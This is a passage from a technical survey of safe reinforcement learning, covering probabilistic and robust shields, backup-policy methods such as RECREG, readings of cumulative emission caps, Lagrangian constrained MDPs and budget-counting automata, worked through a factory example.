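| Corridor | 10 | 12.5 | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 20.4 | 10.0 / 20.2 |
| Power management | 20 | 47.9 | 0 / 77.1 | 47.9 / 100 | 6.2 / 87.0 | 9.7 / 90.8 |
| Small drone grid | 20 | 24.0 | 0 / 20.7 | 24.0 / 100 | 16.0 / 53.8 | 20.0 / 65.6 |
| Large drone grid | 20 | 91.2 | 0 / 16.0 | 13.9 / 91.5 | 19.7 / 73.3 | 20.0 / 74.3 |

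The additive local rule had no effect in two environments and exceeded the limit in both. In the corridor it was as strict as the absolute shield. It did best in the large drone grid, where it met the limit and was more permissive than the safe shields, but the rule does not guarantee this. The original rule with a factor δ was not useful in these tests because the minimum risk was 0 in every environment, so the shield blocked all extra risk. The pessimistic shield was also about as strict as the absolute one.

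The online shield allowed nearly as much as the one built from a log, so a safe shield does not require data collected in advance. It was moderately slower than the absolute shield, handling 700 to 1,800 decisions a second compared with 2,200 to 2,900. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that ignore the history. These did best in power management but were as strict as the absolute shield in the corridor and the large drone grid.

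The share of allowed choices is only a rough guide to reward, since blocking one action may affect reward more than blocking a hundred others. The guarantee also requires knowing the whole MDP, including its probabilities.

### SC2: making the agent divide its risk in advance

In *SC2*, a paper for the 2026 conference on knowledge representation and reasoning (KR), Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli have the agent declare how it will divide the risk. Two of them had developed this idea with Goodall in 2025 for a single risk limit, in a method called ProbShield.

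For a single limit, the state includes one extra number, the allowance y, which starts at p. At each step, the agent chooses a probability d(a) for every action and an allowance y′(a, x′) for every state x′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if no y′(a, x′) is below V(x′) and if

Σ d(a) P(x, a, x′) y′(a, x′) ≤ y

where the sum runs over all actions and next states. The expected allowance therefore never grows. A bad state has V = 1 and uses up an allowance of 1, so the probability of reaching one cannot exceed p.

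In the demand example, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.5. Before it knows the demand, it can assign 1 to high demand and 0 to low demand, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. Every safe policy in the table above corresponds to such a division. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem concerns shields that receive only the agent's choice of action, and here the agent also provides the allowance for the case that will not occur.

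The shield restricts probability distributions over actions rather than individual actions. If the allowance at low demand is 0.3, the agent may choose dirty energy with a probability of at most 0.3.

SC2 extends this to requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In PCTL, P≥q(φ) is true in a state if a run from there satisfies φ with probability at least q. These statements can appear inside one another. SC2 covers a fragment called CPCTL, for "continuing PCTL", which contains

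- labels and negated labels
- conjunctions
- P≥q(Φ W (Φ ∧ Ψ)), where Φ and Ψ are themselves CPCTL formulas

"Always Φ" is the special case in which Ψ is false. The fragment has no "eventually" and no "or" between formulas. The alert rule contains an implication, which is equivalent to an "or", but in the product with its automaton the rule becomes "always not violated", which CPCTL can express.

The experiments use a nested requirement:

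P≥q(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe))

With probability at least q, the agent must never enter a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 0.6. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues interpret such states as ones in which a human might have to take over. The formula also limits the overall risk, because a run that reaches an unsafe state has no chance of staying safe and so fails the condition. With q = 0.9, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most 0.1. With q = 0.5, it is at most 0.4, because the start state must itself offer at least a 0.6 chance of staying safe.

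For each temporal part of the formula, SC2 adds to the state a probability to which the agent has committed itself. For each remaining part, it adds a yes-or-no entry. Before training, SC2 uses dynamic programming to compute which combinations of commitments the agent can keep in each state. During training, a neural network outputs a distribution over actions and new commitments for the next states. If this output is not allowed, the algorithm mixes it with a safe one in a proportion that makes the result allowed.

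SC2 takes the MDP as an input, so it needs the transition probabilities, at least for the features that matter to safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the policies used during training and the final policy all satisfy the formula. They also prove that the best policy in the enlarged MDP earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP. They train the agent with PPO, which is not guaranteed to find this policy.

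The experiments with SC2 used media streaming, a grid with bombs, and two versions of *Pacman*, the larger with over 100,000 states. The reward curves compare q = 0.5 with q = 0.9 but include no unshielded agent and no other method, so they do not show how much the shield reduces reward. The claim that SC2 does not sacrifice optimal reward depends on the theorem.

### Robust shields for unknown probabilities

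When the transition probabilities are unknown, a shield can use estimates from samples, but it may be unsafe if it treats them as exact. Suppose the true probability of an alert is 0.02. There is a 13 percent chance that 100 trials produce no alerts, giving an estimate of 0. A shield using that estimate would treat the two-day batch as free of risk.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals instead. If an event never occurs in N trials, the standard Clopper–Pearson confidence interval runs from 0 to 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), where τ is the accepted probability of error. With τ = 0.05, the upper end is 0.31 after 10 trials, 0.036 after 100 and 0.0002 after 20,000. All the intervals in the model have to be right at once, so each needs a smaller τ. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95 percent, this raises the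 upper end after 100 trials from 0.036 to 0.10.

The intervals define a robust MDP, in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state. The shield plans for the worst one in each set:

β(x) = 1 if x is bad, and otherwise min over a of max over μ of Σ μ(x′) β(x′)

Here μ ranges over the distributions in the set for x and a. The agent again divides an allowance among the possible next states. The shield accepts the division only if the expected allowance stays within the limit under every distribution in the set.

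The method assumes a finite model of whatever is relevant to safety, and a simulator or earlier data for sampling every action in every state. Sampling alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the user must know either which transitions exist or the smallest probability an existing transition can have. The same kind of knowledge made it possible to learn with a guarantee for LTL formulas.

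If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every shielded policy meets the limit during and after training. The 95 percent confidence applies to all the intervals jointly. In the remaining 5 percent of cases, the agent may violate the limit in every run, because it trains with the same faulty shield throughout.

The shield also allows every policy that is safe under all the distributions in the sets. As more samples shrink the sets, the best reward achievable under the shield approaches the best safe reward in the real MDP. But for a fixed number of samples, the bound on the lost reward can be very loose. One version of the bound depends on how long the agent may take to reach a state where its safety is settled. With 20 product states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the conservative formula for this time gives 2 × 10²¹ steps.

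Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with a shield that knew the true probabilities and one that used simple estimates. They tested two variants each of media streaming, the bomb grid and *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. With few samples, the robust shields greatly reduced the reward, and in the slippery version of *Pacman* no robust shield existed at first, because the sets were too large for any policy to meet the limit. With many samples, the reward came close to that of the shield that knew the true probabilities. The shield with simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when it had few or a moderate number of samples.

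### RECREG: learning a backup policy

A robust shield needs all its samples before training begins. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that can also learn about risk while the agent acts. The method enforces regular safety properties, which are those whose bad prefixes a DFA can recognise. Every LTL safety formula expresses such a property.

RECREG trains two policies on the product, a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run. If the risk is below that step's threshold ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

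The thresholds must add up to no more than the overall limit ε. For a run of T steps, each could be ε/T. For an endless run, the threshold at step t could be proportional to 1/(t + 1)². If the shield estimates risks correctly and the backup policy's risk from the start state is below ε, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the shielded agent stays within the limit whatever the task policy does.

Equal thresholds can be very restrictive. In the example with three slots and ε = 0.2, treating each slot as one step gives a threshold of about 0.067. The compulsory batch gives even the safest action a risk of 0.1, which is above the threshold, so the backup policy would make every decision and leave both optional slots empty.

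Goodall and Belardinelli therefore suggest keeping a remaining budget and subtracting only the risk of an immediate violation. The agent may fill the first slot because 0.19 is below 0.2. That uses 0.1 of the budget and, if no alert comes, leaves (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.11. A second optional batch would again have a risk of 0.19, which exceeds the remaining budget, so the shield blocks it. The compulsory batch fits the remaining budget, and the total risk is 0.19.

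When the shield rejects an action, the algorithm also sets that action's estimated value to 0. The theory assumes rewards are never negative, so 0 is the lowest possible value and the task policy learns not to keep proposing the action.

RECREG has three modes for finite environments:

| Mode | How it finds the risk | During training | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | calculates it from known transition probabilities | limit holds from the first run | limit holds |
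| Model-based | estimates the probabilities from the agent's own steps | limit holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough | limit holds |
| Model-free | learns the risk directly, without a model | no guarantee until the estimates are accurate | limit holds |

All three assume that a dangerous action reveals its danger within some fixed number of steps H. A car that brakes too late, for example, hits the obstacle soon afterwards. In the model-based mode, the required number of visits to each state and action grows in proportion to

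(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

where ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk and δ the probability that the estimate fails. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01, 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 900 million visits, apart from a constant factor. No practical training run would reach that number for every pair, so the guarantee during training is mostly theoretical in this mode. After convergence, the task policy earns the most reward possible under the step-by-step thresholds, but a policy that divides the risk differently might earn more.

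Goodall and Belardinelli nevertheless found that RECREG reached the required safety in almost all of their small environments, and the exceptions were mainly the larger ones. The other methods they tested, including several that add penalties to the reward, were less reliable. They also compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield. Each pair gives the average return per run and the measured probability of staying safe.

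| Environment | Required safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 0.93 / 0.978 |
| Bomb grid | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
| Small *Pacman* | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

Two of the measured probabilities are slightly below the requirement, but by no more than the reported margin of error. RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in every environment, even though in theory ProbShield can represent the best safe policy and RECREG may not be able to. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's large action space, since the agent has to learn an allowance for every possible next state as well as an action. In media streaming, the ProbShield agent used only about a quarter of the risk it was allowed.

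For environments with images as input, RECREG uses DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that trains a neural network to predict what will happen next. The shield uses this network to simulate the proposed action and the backup policy, and counts the predicted violations. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Tracking this rule takes a DFA with 31 states. RECREG earned more reward than the other safety methods based on DreamerV3 and had a low rate of violations. Unlike Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for the same game, RECREG had to learn about danger from the screen. Its limit on risk therefore holds only if the network's predictions are accurate enough, which training does not guarantee.

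## What a cumulative emission limit can mean

The factory's third rule allows at most 30 tonnes of CO2 in ten days. Demand is random, so total emissions can differ from run to run, and the limit could apply to the average over runs, to most runs or to every run. Researchers use all three meanings, and a policy that satisfies one can badly violate another.

### Four readings

Let cₜ be the emissions on day t, counting from 0, and let C = c₀ + c₁ + … + c₉ be the total for the period. Consider a policy that makes three units every day. With probability 0.5, it makes two of the thirty units with dirty energy and emits 2 × 3 + 28 × 0.5 = 20 tonnes. Otherwise, it makes ten of them with dirty energy and emits 10 × 3 + 20 × 0.5 = 40 tonnes.

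| Reading | Formula | The 20-or-40 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted limit | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ 30 | meets it |
| Average limit | E[C] ≤ 30 | meets it exactly |
| Chance limit | P(C ≤ 30) ≥ 1 − δ | breaks it for every δ below 0.5 |
| Hard limit | C ≤ 30 on every possible run | breaks it |

The policy meets the cap on average but exceeds it by a third in half of all periods. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) objects to average limits for the same reason: a policy can stay within its expected budget and still have short bursts of unsafe behaviour.

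A hard limit implies the other three. An average limit implies the discounted one, because emissions are never negative and discounting can only shrink them. No other implication holds in general:

- A policy that emits 31 tonnes with probability 0.96 and nothing otherwise has an average of 29.8, but it almost always breaks the cap.
- A policy that emits 29 tonnes with probability 0.9 and 90 tonnes otherwise meets the chance limit with δ = 0.1, but its average is 35.1.
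- A factory that emits nothing for six days and 9 tonnes on each of the last four always emits 36 tonnes. Its discounted total is only 24.5, so it meets the discounted limit and breaks all the others.

### What discounting does to a tonne

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a tonne emitted at step 50 counts as only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 tonnes, although the whole tonne enters the atmosphere no matter when it is emitted. Discounting makes sense for profit, since money earned later is usually worth less, and it keeps the sum finite when a run never ends.

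Over an endless run, a discounted limit therefore puts no cap on total physical emissions. A limit of 30 allows 1.5 tonnes a day forever, or almost 550 tonnes a year. It also allows the factory to close for 35 days and then emit 9 tonnes a day forever.

For a fixed period, a stricter discounted limit can enforce the average limit. Every day in a ten-day period has a weight of at least 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63, so a discounted limit of 0.63 × 30 ≈ 18.9 tonnes ensures that the expected total is at most 30 tonnes. For a year with the same 30-tonne limit, the discounted limit would have to be about a quarter of a gram. Setting γ = 1 for emissions is simpler and works if every run ends.

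The discounted total equals the factory's expected lifetime emissions if the factory has a 0.05 probability of shutting down for good at the end of each day.

### From an average to a probability

An average says little about the chance of an overrun unless it is far below the cap. If a policy reaches 30 tonnes with probability p, those runs alone contribute at least 30p to the average. This gives Markov's inequality:

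P(C ≥ 30) ≤ E[C] / 30

To guarantee a chance of at most 10 percent in this way, the average must be at most 3 tonnes, which is enough for six clean units in ten days. The inequality cannot be improved without further information, because a policy that emits 30 tonnes with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise has an average of exactly 3. For most policies, though, the bound is far too pessimistic. A factory that makes thirty clean units always emits 15 tonnes, so it never reaches 30, but Markov's inequality only shows that its chance of reaching 30 is at most 50 percent.

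Knowing how much the total varies helps a great deal. Cantelli's inequality uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

P(C ≥ 30) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (30 − μ)²), for μ < 30

With a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, a mean of 24 tonnes is low enough to limit the chance of exceeding the cap to 10 percent. In general, the mean must be at least three standard deviations below the cap to limit that chance to 10 percent, and at least seven to limit it to 2 percent.

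A more direct approach is to assign each run a cost of 1 if it exceeds the cap and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of an overrun, so a limit on that probability becomes a limit on the average of this new cost. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use one training method for limits on cumulative cost and limits on probability, but stress that the two are not equivalent.

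Overruns become rare just when the policy is nearly safe enough, which leaves little to learn from. At a rate of 2 percent, a hundred runs contain about two overruns. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore present an algorithm called Canary that uses Cantelli's inequality during training. One of their tests resembles an emission cap. A simulated four-legged robot must run as fast as possible, and at most 2 percent of its runs may use more than 150 units of battery energy. They trained each method thirty times and averaged the results over the second half of training.

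Without any limit, the robot exceeded its energy budget in 69.4 percent of runs. A method that counts overruns directly reduced this to 3.0 percent, and Canary reduced it to 0.2 percent. Canary's extra caution lowered its reward to 81, compared with 203 for the counting method. In the two other environments, 87 percent of Canary's training runs met the 2 percent limit, and a competing method did equally well in one of those environments.

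Tangri and Calliess also show that assuming totals follow a normal distribution can greatly underestimate the chance of an overrun. For Canary's robot, overruns would occur about once in a billion runs under a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. The actual rate was about two million times higher.

### Constrained MDPs and a price for emissions

Most research on cumulative limits uses the discounted or the average reading. The standard model is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to an ordinary MDP. In the discounted version, the agent maximises

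E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + …] subject to E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + …] ≤ d

If the transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves this problem exactly. The unknowns are the discounted shares of time that the factory spends in each state taking each action, so 18 states and eight actions give 144 unknowns. Profit and emissions are both weighted sums of these shares.

A learning agent usually relies on the Lagrangian method instead, which replaces the limit with a price λ per tonne, called the multiplier:

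1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train the agent for a while on the reward R(s, a) − λc(s, a).
3. Estimate the discounted emissions Ĵ of the current policy.
4. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η(Ĵ − d)), where η is a small step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the limit. The multiplier rises while the factory emits too much and falls when the factory has budget to spare. Unlike the fine for dirty production during an alert, it doesn't have to be worked out in advance.

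The right price for the factory is 1.2 per tonne. At a price of λ per tonne, a dirty unit costs 2 + 3λ and a clean one 5 + 0.5λ, and the two are equal at λ = 1.2. The choice of energy does not affect tomorrow's stock or demand, so the factory should always use dirty energy below this price and always use clean energy above it.

The best multiplier also gives the value of a looser limit. Rawat calls it the shadow price and calculates it as 1.20 for his factory, so one more tonne of discounted budget would add 1.20 to the discounted profit.

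### Why the best policy may toss a coin

In an ordinary MDP, some optimal policy always chooses the same action in the same state. With a limit on expected emissions, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the factory makes a single unit that is certain to sell, and its expected emissions may be at most 1.75 tonnes. Dirty energy emits 3 tonnes, so a policy without randomness has to use clean energy, for a profit of 5. A policy that chooses each energy source with probability 1/2 emits 1.75 tonnes on average and earns an average profit of 6.5.

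According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the optimal policy randomises in no more states than there are limits. Even this small amount of randomness can produce a large gain. In another of Rawat's examples, an operator with a limited replacement budget has to decide when to replace a worn engine. The best policy without randomness never replaces the engine and earns 3.45. Replacing a worn engine with probability 0.41 uses the budget exactly and earns 4.67.

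The coin works only because the limit applies to an average. In the single-unit example, the factory emits either 0.5 or 3 tonnes, so under a hard limit of 1.75 tonnes it would have to use clean energy every time.

The need to randomise also causes trouble for the Lagrangian method. At any price below 1.2, the single-unit factory always uses dirty energy and exceeds the limit, and above 1.2 it always uses clean energy and leaves budget unused. At exactly 1.2, it earns the same either way, so the price gives it no reason to pick the right mixture. During training, the price can move back and forth across 1.2, so that the policies average out to the right mixture but the last one does not match it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighting of the rewards produces the optimal policy. Its remedy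 is to show the agent the current multiplier and keep updating that multiplier during operation.

A price per tonne also doesn't depend on how much the factory has already emitted. The thirty-first tonne costs as much as the first, although it breaks the 30-tonne cap. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) instead penalises whole runs that exceed the limit. With an infinite penalty, the optimal policies are the same as under a hard limit. The method requires adding the running total of emissions to the state.

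### The carbon-constrained factory

Rawat tested the Lagrangian method on the factory introduced at the beginning, without the alert rule or the ten-day period. He first calculated the policy with the highest profit and set the carbon budget at 31.35 tonnes, 30 percent of that policy's discounted emissions. He then trained ten Q-learning agents without the limit and ten with the Lagrangian method, and compared both groups with the exact solution from linear programming.

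| Method | Discounted profit | Discounted emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a limit | 257.8 | 99.08 |
| Lagrangian Q-learning | 178.4 | 28.44 |
| Linear programming with the limit | 186.4 | 31.35 |

The Lagrangian agents emitted 71 percent less than the unconstrained ones and earned 31 percent less. Their profit was about 4 percent below the exact optimum. Part of this gap exists only because Rawat stopped the test runs after 100 days, which left out some later profit. Unlike the learned policies, the exact solution randomises between dirty and clean energy in a single state.

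The agents' average emissions are within the budget, but emissions vary widely between policies. The standard error of 3.60 over ten agents corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 tonnes. Since emissions cannot be negative, this average and spread are possible only if at least one of the ten policies exceeded the budget of 31.35 tonnes.

The multiplier settled at about 1.40, above the correct price of 1.20, so the price was high enough. At 1.40, clean energy is cheaper for every unit, and a factory that uses only clean energy emits at most 1.5 tonnes a day, or 30 discounted tonnes. A policy that exceeded 31.35 must therefore have used dirty energy when clean energy was cheaper, which means that at least one agent had not learned the best response to the price.

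The simulation tests only the discounted limit. Its budget of 31.35, spread evenly, allows about 1.57 tonnes a day forever, or about 570 tonnes a year, so it is quite different from the cap of 30 tonnes in ten days despite the similar number. Rawat reports averages, which do not show how often individual runs would exceed a physical cap.

### Keeping the price steady

The multiplier in this simulation rose smoothly and barely overshot its final value, but multipliers are often less stable. The agent keeps violating the limit if the multiplier adjusts too slowly, and becomes needlessly cautious if it adjusts too strongly. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the usual update responds only to the accumulated excess. They add two terms from control engineering, one for the present excess and one for how fast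 it is changing. This reduced oscillation and improved results on a standard set of safety tasks.

The added terms also need tuning. In a task where a simulated car pushes an object, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes a rival controller, varied the weight on the rate-of-change term. The violation rate was 51 percent with a weight of 1 and 99.8 percent with a weight of 0.001. In a second task, it was above 99 percent at every setting tried. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several limits at once, only a narrow range of settings kept the costs steadily near their limits.

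Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add that the guarantees of Lagrangian methods are asymptotic, so the agent may exceed even its average limit during training. Mestres and colleagues choose each update so that the policy stays close to the permitted region. They prove that if the first policy is safe, any later excess stays below a bound with high probability. The bound shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update, down to a level set by the bias in its estimates. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid robot and a drone do not meet all the proof's assumptions.

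### Which reading suits a legal cap

Suppose a permit allows a plant to emit at most 30 tonnes in each ten-day period. An inspector compares the measured total for the period with 30 tonnes. A measured total of 40 tonnes breaches the permit even if the policy's expected total is below 30. The natural reading of such a permit is therefore the hard limit.

The factory can meet a hard limit because its emissions depend only on its own actions and it can always switch to clean energy in time. If emissions also depended on random events, such as a filter failure, a hard limit might be impossible to guarantee, and a chance limit with a small δ would be the closest substitute. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) uses chance limits for chemical plants and describes limits on expected cost as typically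 insufficient for most engineering systems.

The right choice of δ depends on how often the limit applies. A year has about 36 ten-day periods. If the factory breaks the cap in each with probability 0.1, independently of the others, it has a 98 percent chance of at least one violation in the year. To keep that chance below 5 percent, δ has to be about 0.001.

A limit on the average is the right choice when only the sum over many runs matters. CO2's effect on the climate depends on total emissions, so 40 tonnes from one factory and 20 from another do the same damage as 30 from each. Suppose a company has a joint cap of 3,000 tonnes for a hundred factories, and each emits 18 or 38 tonnes with equal chance. Each factory exceeds 30 tonnes half the time, but if they vary independently, the company exceeds its cap less than 2 percent of the time. Limiting each factory's average to slightly below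 30 tonnes is enough, and a hard limit on each one would reduce profit for little benefit.

This depends on the factories being independent. If all hundred respond to the same surge in demand, they emit 38 tonnes together, and the company exceeds its cap half the time. Averages are also a poor target for a pollutant that is harmless in small amounts but poisonous above a threshold, because a week of low emissions does not undo the harm from a week above the threshold.

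## Enforcing a cap with a budget counter

If a permit limits the factory to 30 tonnes in every ten-day period, the controller needs a running total of emissions each morning. LTL has no operator that adds amounts, so a formula cannot state the cap directly. A finite automaton can still keep the total if the cap is fixed and emissions are counted in whole units.

### Counting tonnes with an automaton

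An LTL formula can limit a sum only by spelling out the combinations that exceed it. Let "full" hold on days when the factory makes three dirty units and emits 9 tonnes. Four such days break the cap, and the following formula rules them out:

¬F(full ∧ X F(full ∧ X F(full ∧ X F full)))

But three full days and one day with two dirty units also break the cap, with 33 tonnes. The formula would need more clauses to cover every order of that combination and of every other combination that breaks the cap. The factory's daily emissions can take seven values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3, 6 and 9 tonnes), so a ten-day period has 7¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 282 million.

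An automaton needs only the total. All seven values are multiples of half a tonne, so the cap is 60 steps. The counter has one state for each total from 0 to 60, which makes 61, and one state called "exceeded". If u is the total so far and m is the number of steps added today, then

δ(u, m) = u + m if u + m ≤ 60, and "exceeded" otherwise

and the automaton never leaves "exceeded". Suppose the factory makes three dirty units, then three clean ones, two dirty, three dirty and two dirty. The counter goes from 0 to 18, 21, 33 and 51, and the fifth day would bring it to 63, so it enters "exceeded". Five labels can encode the day's amount as a binary number, because the largest amount is 18.

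The size of the counter depends on the step. In kilograms, the same cap needs 30,001 values and an "exceeded" state, or 30,002 states. This particular factory would reach only 62 of them, because it always emits multiples of 500 kilograms, but a plant with a meter that can show any whole number of kilograms could reach them all. Joining the counter to the rest of the model multiplies the numbers:

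| Model | Half-tonne steps | Kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Emission counter | 62 | 30,002 |
| With the alert automaton (3 states) | 186 | 90,006 |
| With the factory's 54 states | 10,044 | 4,860,324 |
| With the day of the period (1 to 10) | 100,440 | 48,603,240 |

Merging all the violated states reduces the combined states of the counter and the alert automaton from 186 to 2 × 61 + 1 = 123. But an agent that learns a table of values still has to visit every reachable state many times, which is a strong reason to choose a coarse step.

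### Rounding up

A counter with coarse steps must round emissions that fall between them. Rounding each day's emissions up to the next half tonne is sound because the counter never falls below the true total, so if the counter stays at or below 30 tonnes, real emissions do too.

Rounding each day's emissions up to the next half tonne can leave part of the budget unused. A factory that emits 2.51 tonnes a day counts as emitting 3, so the counter reaches 30 after ten days although the true total is 25.1. The overcount is always less than half a tonne a day, or 5 tonnes over the ten days. With kilogram steps, it would be less than 10 kilograms over the same period. Rounding to the nearest half tonne is unsafe because the errors can add up, letting true emissions exceed the cap by as much as 2.5 tonnes.

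A meter that shows the cumulative total avoids most of the loss. The automaton can count how many half-tonne marks the meter has passed, so rounding affects the total once instead of ten times and wastes at most half a tonne. The meter's exact reading must then be part of the environment's state.

In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) used a coarse sum of this kind for simulated robots. One of their rules forbids the robot from moving its joints too forcefully, which they measure by adding up the sizes of the joint movements. They sort each size into one of a few classes so that a DFA can compute an approximate sum.

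### Logics that can add

Instead of building a counter by hand, a designer could use a logic with sums. Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal specifications with accumulative values*, add statements such as Sum(v) ≥ c, which is true when the values of v from the start of the run up to now add up to at least c. A similar statement, Avg(v) ≥ c, refers to the average so far. They study these additions in several logics, including computation tree logic (CTL), where A means "on every run" and E means "on some run". With half-tonne steps, the cap becomes

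AG ¬(Sum(emissions) ≥ 30.5)

Model checking CTL formulas with sums is decidable if their only temporal operators are AX, EX, AG and EF, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer. Designers can use these formulas to limit the average waiting time between a request and its grant. Adding the same sums to LTL or full CTL makes model checking undecidable.

No algorithm can check every formula that combines sums with an operator such as EG, which means "on some run, always". Consider programs with two whole-number variables that they can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they ever stop. A finite system can imitate one of these programs by guessing the result of each comparison. A formula with sums can check each guess, because "x is zero" means that Sum(x) ≥ 0 is true and Sum(x) ≥ 1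 is false. The formula EG(the guess is right and the program has not stopped) is then true exactly when the program runs forever, so an algorithm that could check every such formula could also decide whether each program stops.

The factory's cap avoids this difficulty because total emissions never go down and the counter can stop at "exceeded". If the rule were instead that emissions must never exceed the credits bought so far, the factory could save up credits without limit, and no finite automaton could track the balance.

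A decidable logic can still take a lot of computation to check. *Counting CTL* (2012) gives exact complexity results for almost all the counting logics it introduces, when constants are written in binary. In binary, a short formula can correspond to a very large automaton. For example, the number 30,000 has 15 binary digits, while the counter for it has 30,002 states.

Boker and colleagues also show that LTL stays decidable when extended with statements about the average over an entire infinite run. Such a statement could require emissions to average below 3 tonnes a day in the long run, but it would not limit any single ten-day period, because low emissions in one month can offset high emissions in another.

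### The budget shield

With the counter in place, a shield could block any action that would lead to "exceeded". Quint and colleagues enforce their rules this way. Before the agent acts, their program simulates the automaton's next step. If that step is a violation, the program moves on to the agent's next-best action. They point out that looking one step ahead guarantees safety only if some harmless action is always available.

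The factory has such an action as long as it may produce nothing. But suppose a contract requires at least one freshly made unit every day, so the factory can't deliver from stock. If it emits 9, 9, 9 and 3 tonnes on the first four days, it has stayed within the cap but has no emissions budget left for the other six, so on day 5 it must break either the permit or the contract.

The shield therefore has to hold back enough budget for the days to come. Let Nₖ(x) be the lowest total that the factory can be sure not to exceed over the next k days, starting from state x. It follows from

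N₀(x) = 0

Nₖ(x) = min over a of max over x′ of [c(x, a, x′) + Nₖ₋₁(x′)]

Here a ranges over the actions that meet the factory's other obligations, x′ over the states that may come next, and c is the day's emissions. With k days to go and a remaining budget b, the shield allows action a if

max over x′ of [c(x, a, x′) + Nₖ₋₁(x′)] ≤ b

An action passes if its worst-case emissions, plus the least the factory may need afterwards, fit the remaining budget.

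Suppose 5 tonnes remain in the budget on the morning of day 8. The contract requires at least one unit on each of days 9 and 10, and making a unit with clean energy uses half a tonne, so the reserve is 1 tonne.

| Action on day 8 | Emissions today | With the reserve | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clean unit | 0.5 | 1.5 | allowed |
| 2 clean units | 1 | 2 | allowed |
| 3 clean units | 1.5 | 2.5 | allowed |
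| 1 dirty unit | 3 | 4 | allowed |
| 2 dirty units | 6 | 7 | blocked |
| 3 dirty units | 9 | 10 | blocked |

The reserve matters when the budget is slightly smaller. With 3.5 tonnes left, a shield that looks only one day ahead would allow one dirty unit, since it fits today's budget. The budget shield blocks it because only half a tonne would remain for two days that together need one tonne.

The proof for ordinary shields also applies here. If Nₖ(x) ≤ b at the start, the action that achieves the minimum passes the test, and after any allowed action the remaining budget is at least Nₖ₋₁(x′) in every possible next state x′. The shield therefore always has an allowed action, and the budget never becomes negative. The shield blocks an action only if no later choices could guarantee staying within the cap after it.

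Running the safe-state computation for ordinary shields on the product with the counter would give the same result, but it would examine every budget value separately. The recursion instead stores the smallest sufficient budget for each state and day, so the shield can compare exact amounts without rounding.

Like other absolute shields, this one can be over-cautious. If the customer may order up to three units on any day, the reserve for two days rises to 2 × 1.5 = 3 tonnes. One dirty unit on day 8 would then require 6 tonnes, so the shield would block it, even if the customer usually orders only one unit.

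### Learning with the remaining budget in the state

A shield keeps the factory within the cap, but the agent still needs to see how much of the budget is left to learn to use it well. Quint and colleagues tested showing an agent the state of a rule's automaton in 12 simulated robot tasks, though their rule was about distance to hazards rather than a sum. Showing the state reduced violations in nine tasks and increased the reward in seven.

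Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget itself to the state. The name stands for "safety augmented". If d is the budget, cₜ the cost at step t and γ the discount factor for costs, then

z₀ = d

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Without discounting, z is the amount left. With γ = 0.95, an unused budget of 30 grows to about 31.6 overnight, because tomorrow's tonnes count for less. The agent receives its ordinary reward while z is at least 0 and an infinite penalty once z is negative, so any policy with a finite expected penalty stays within the limit with probability 1.

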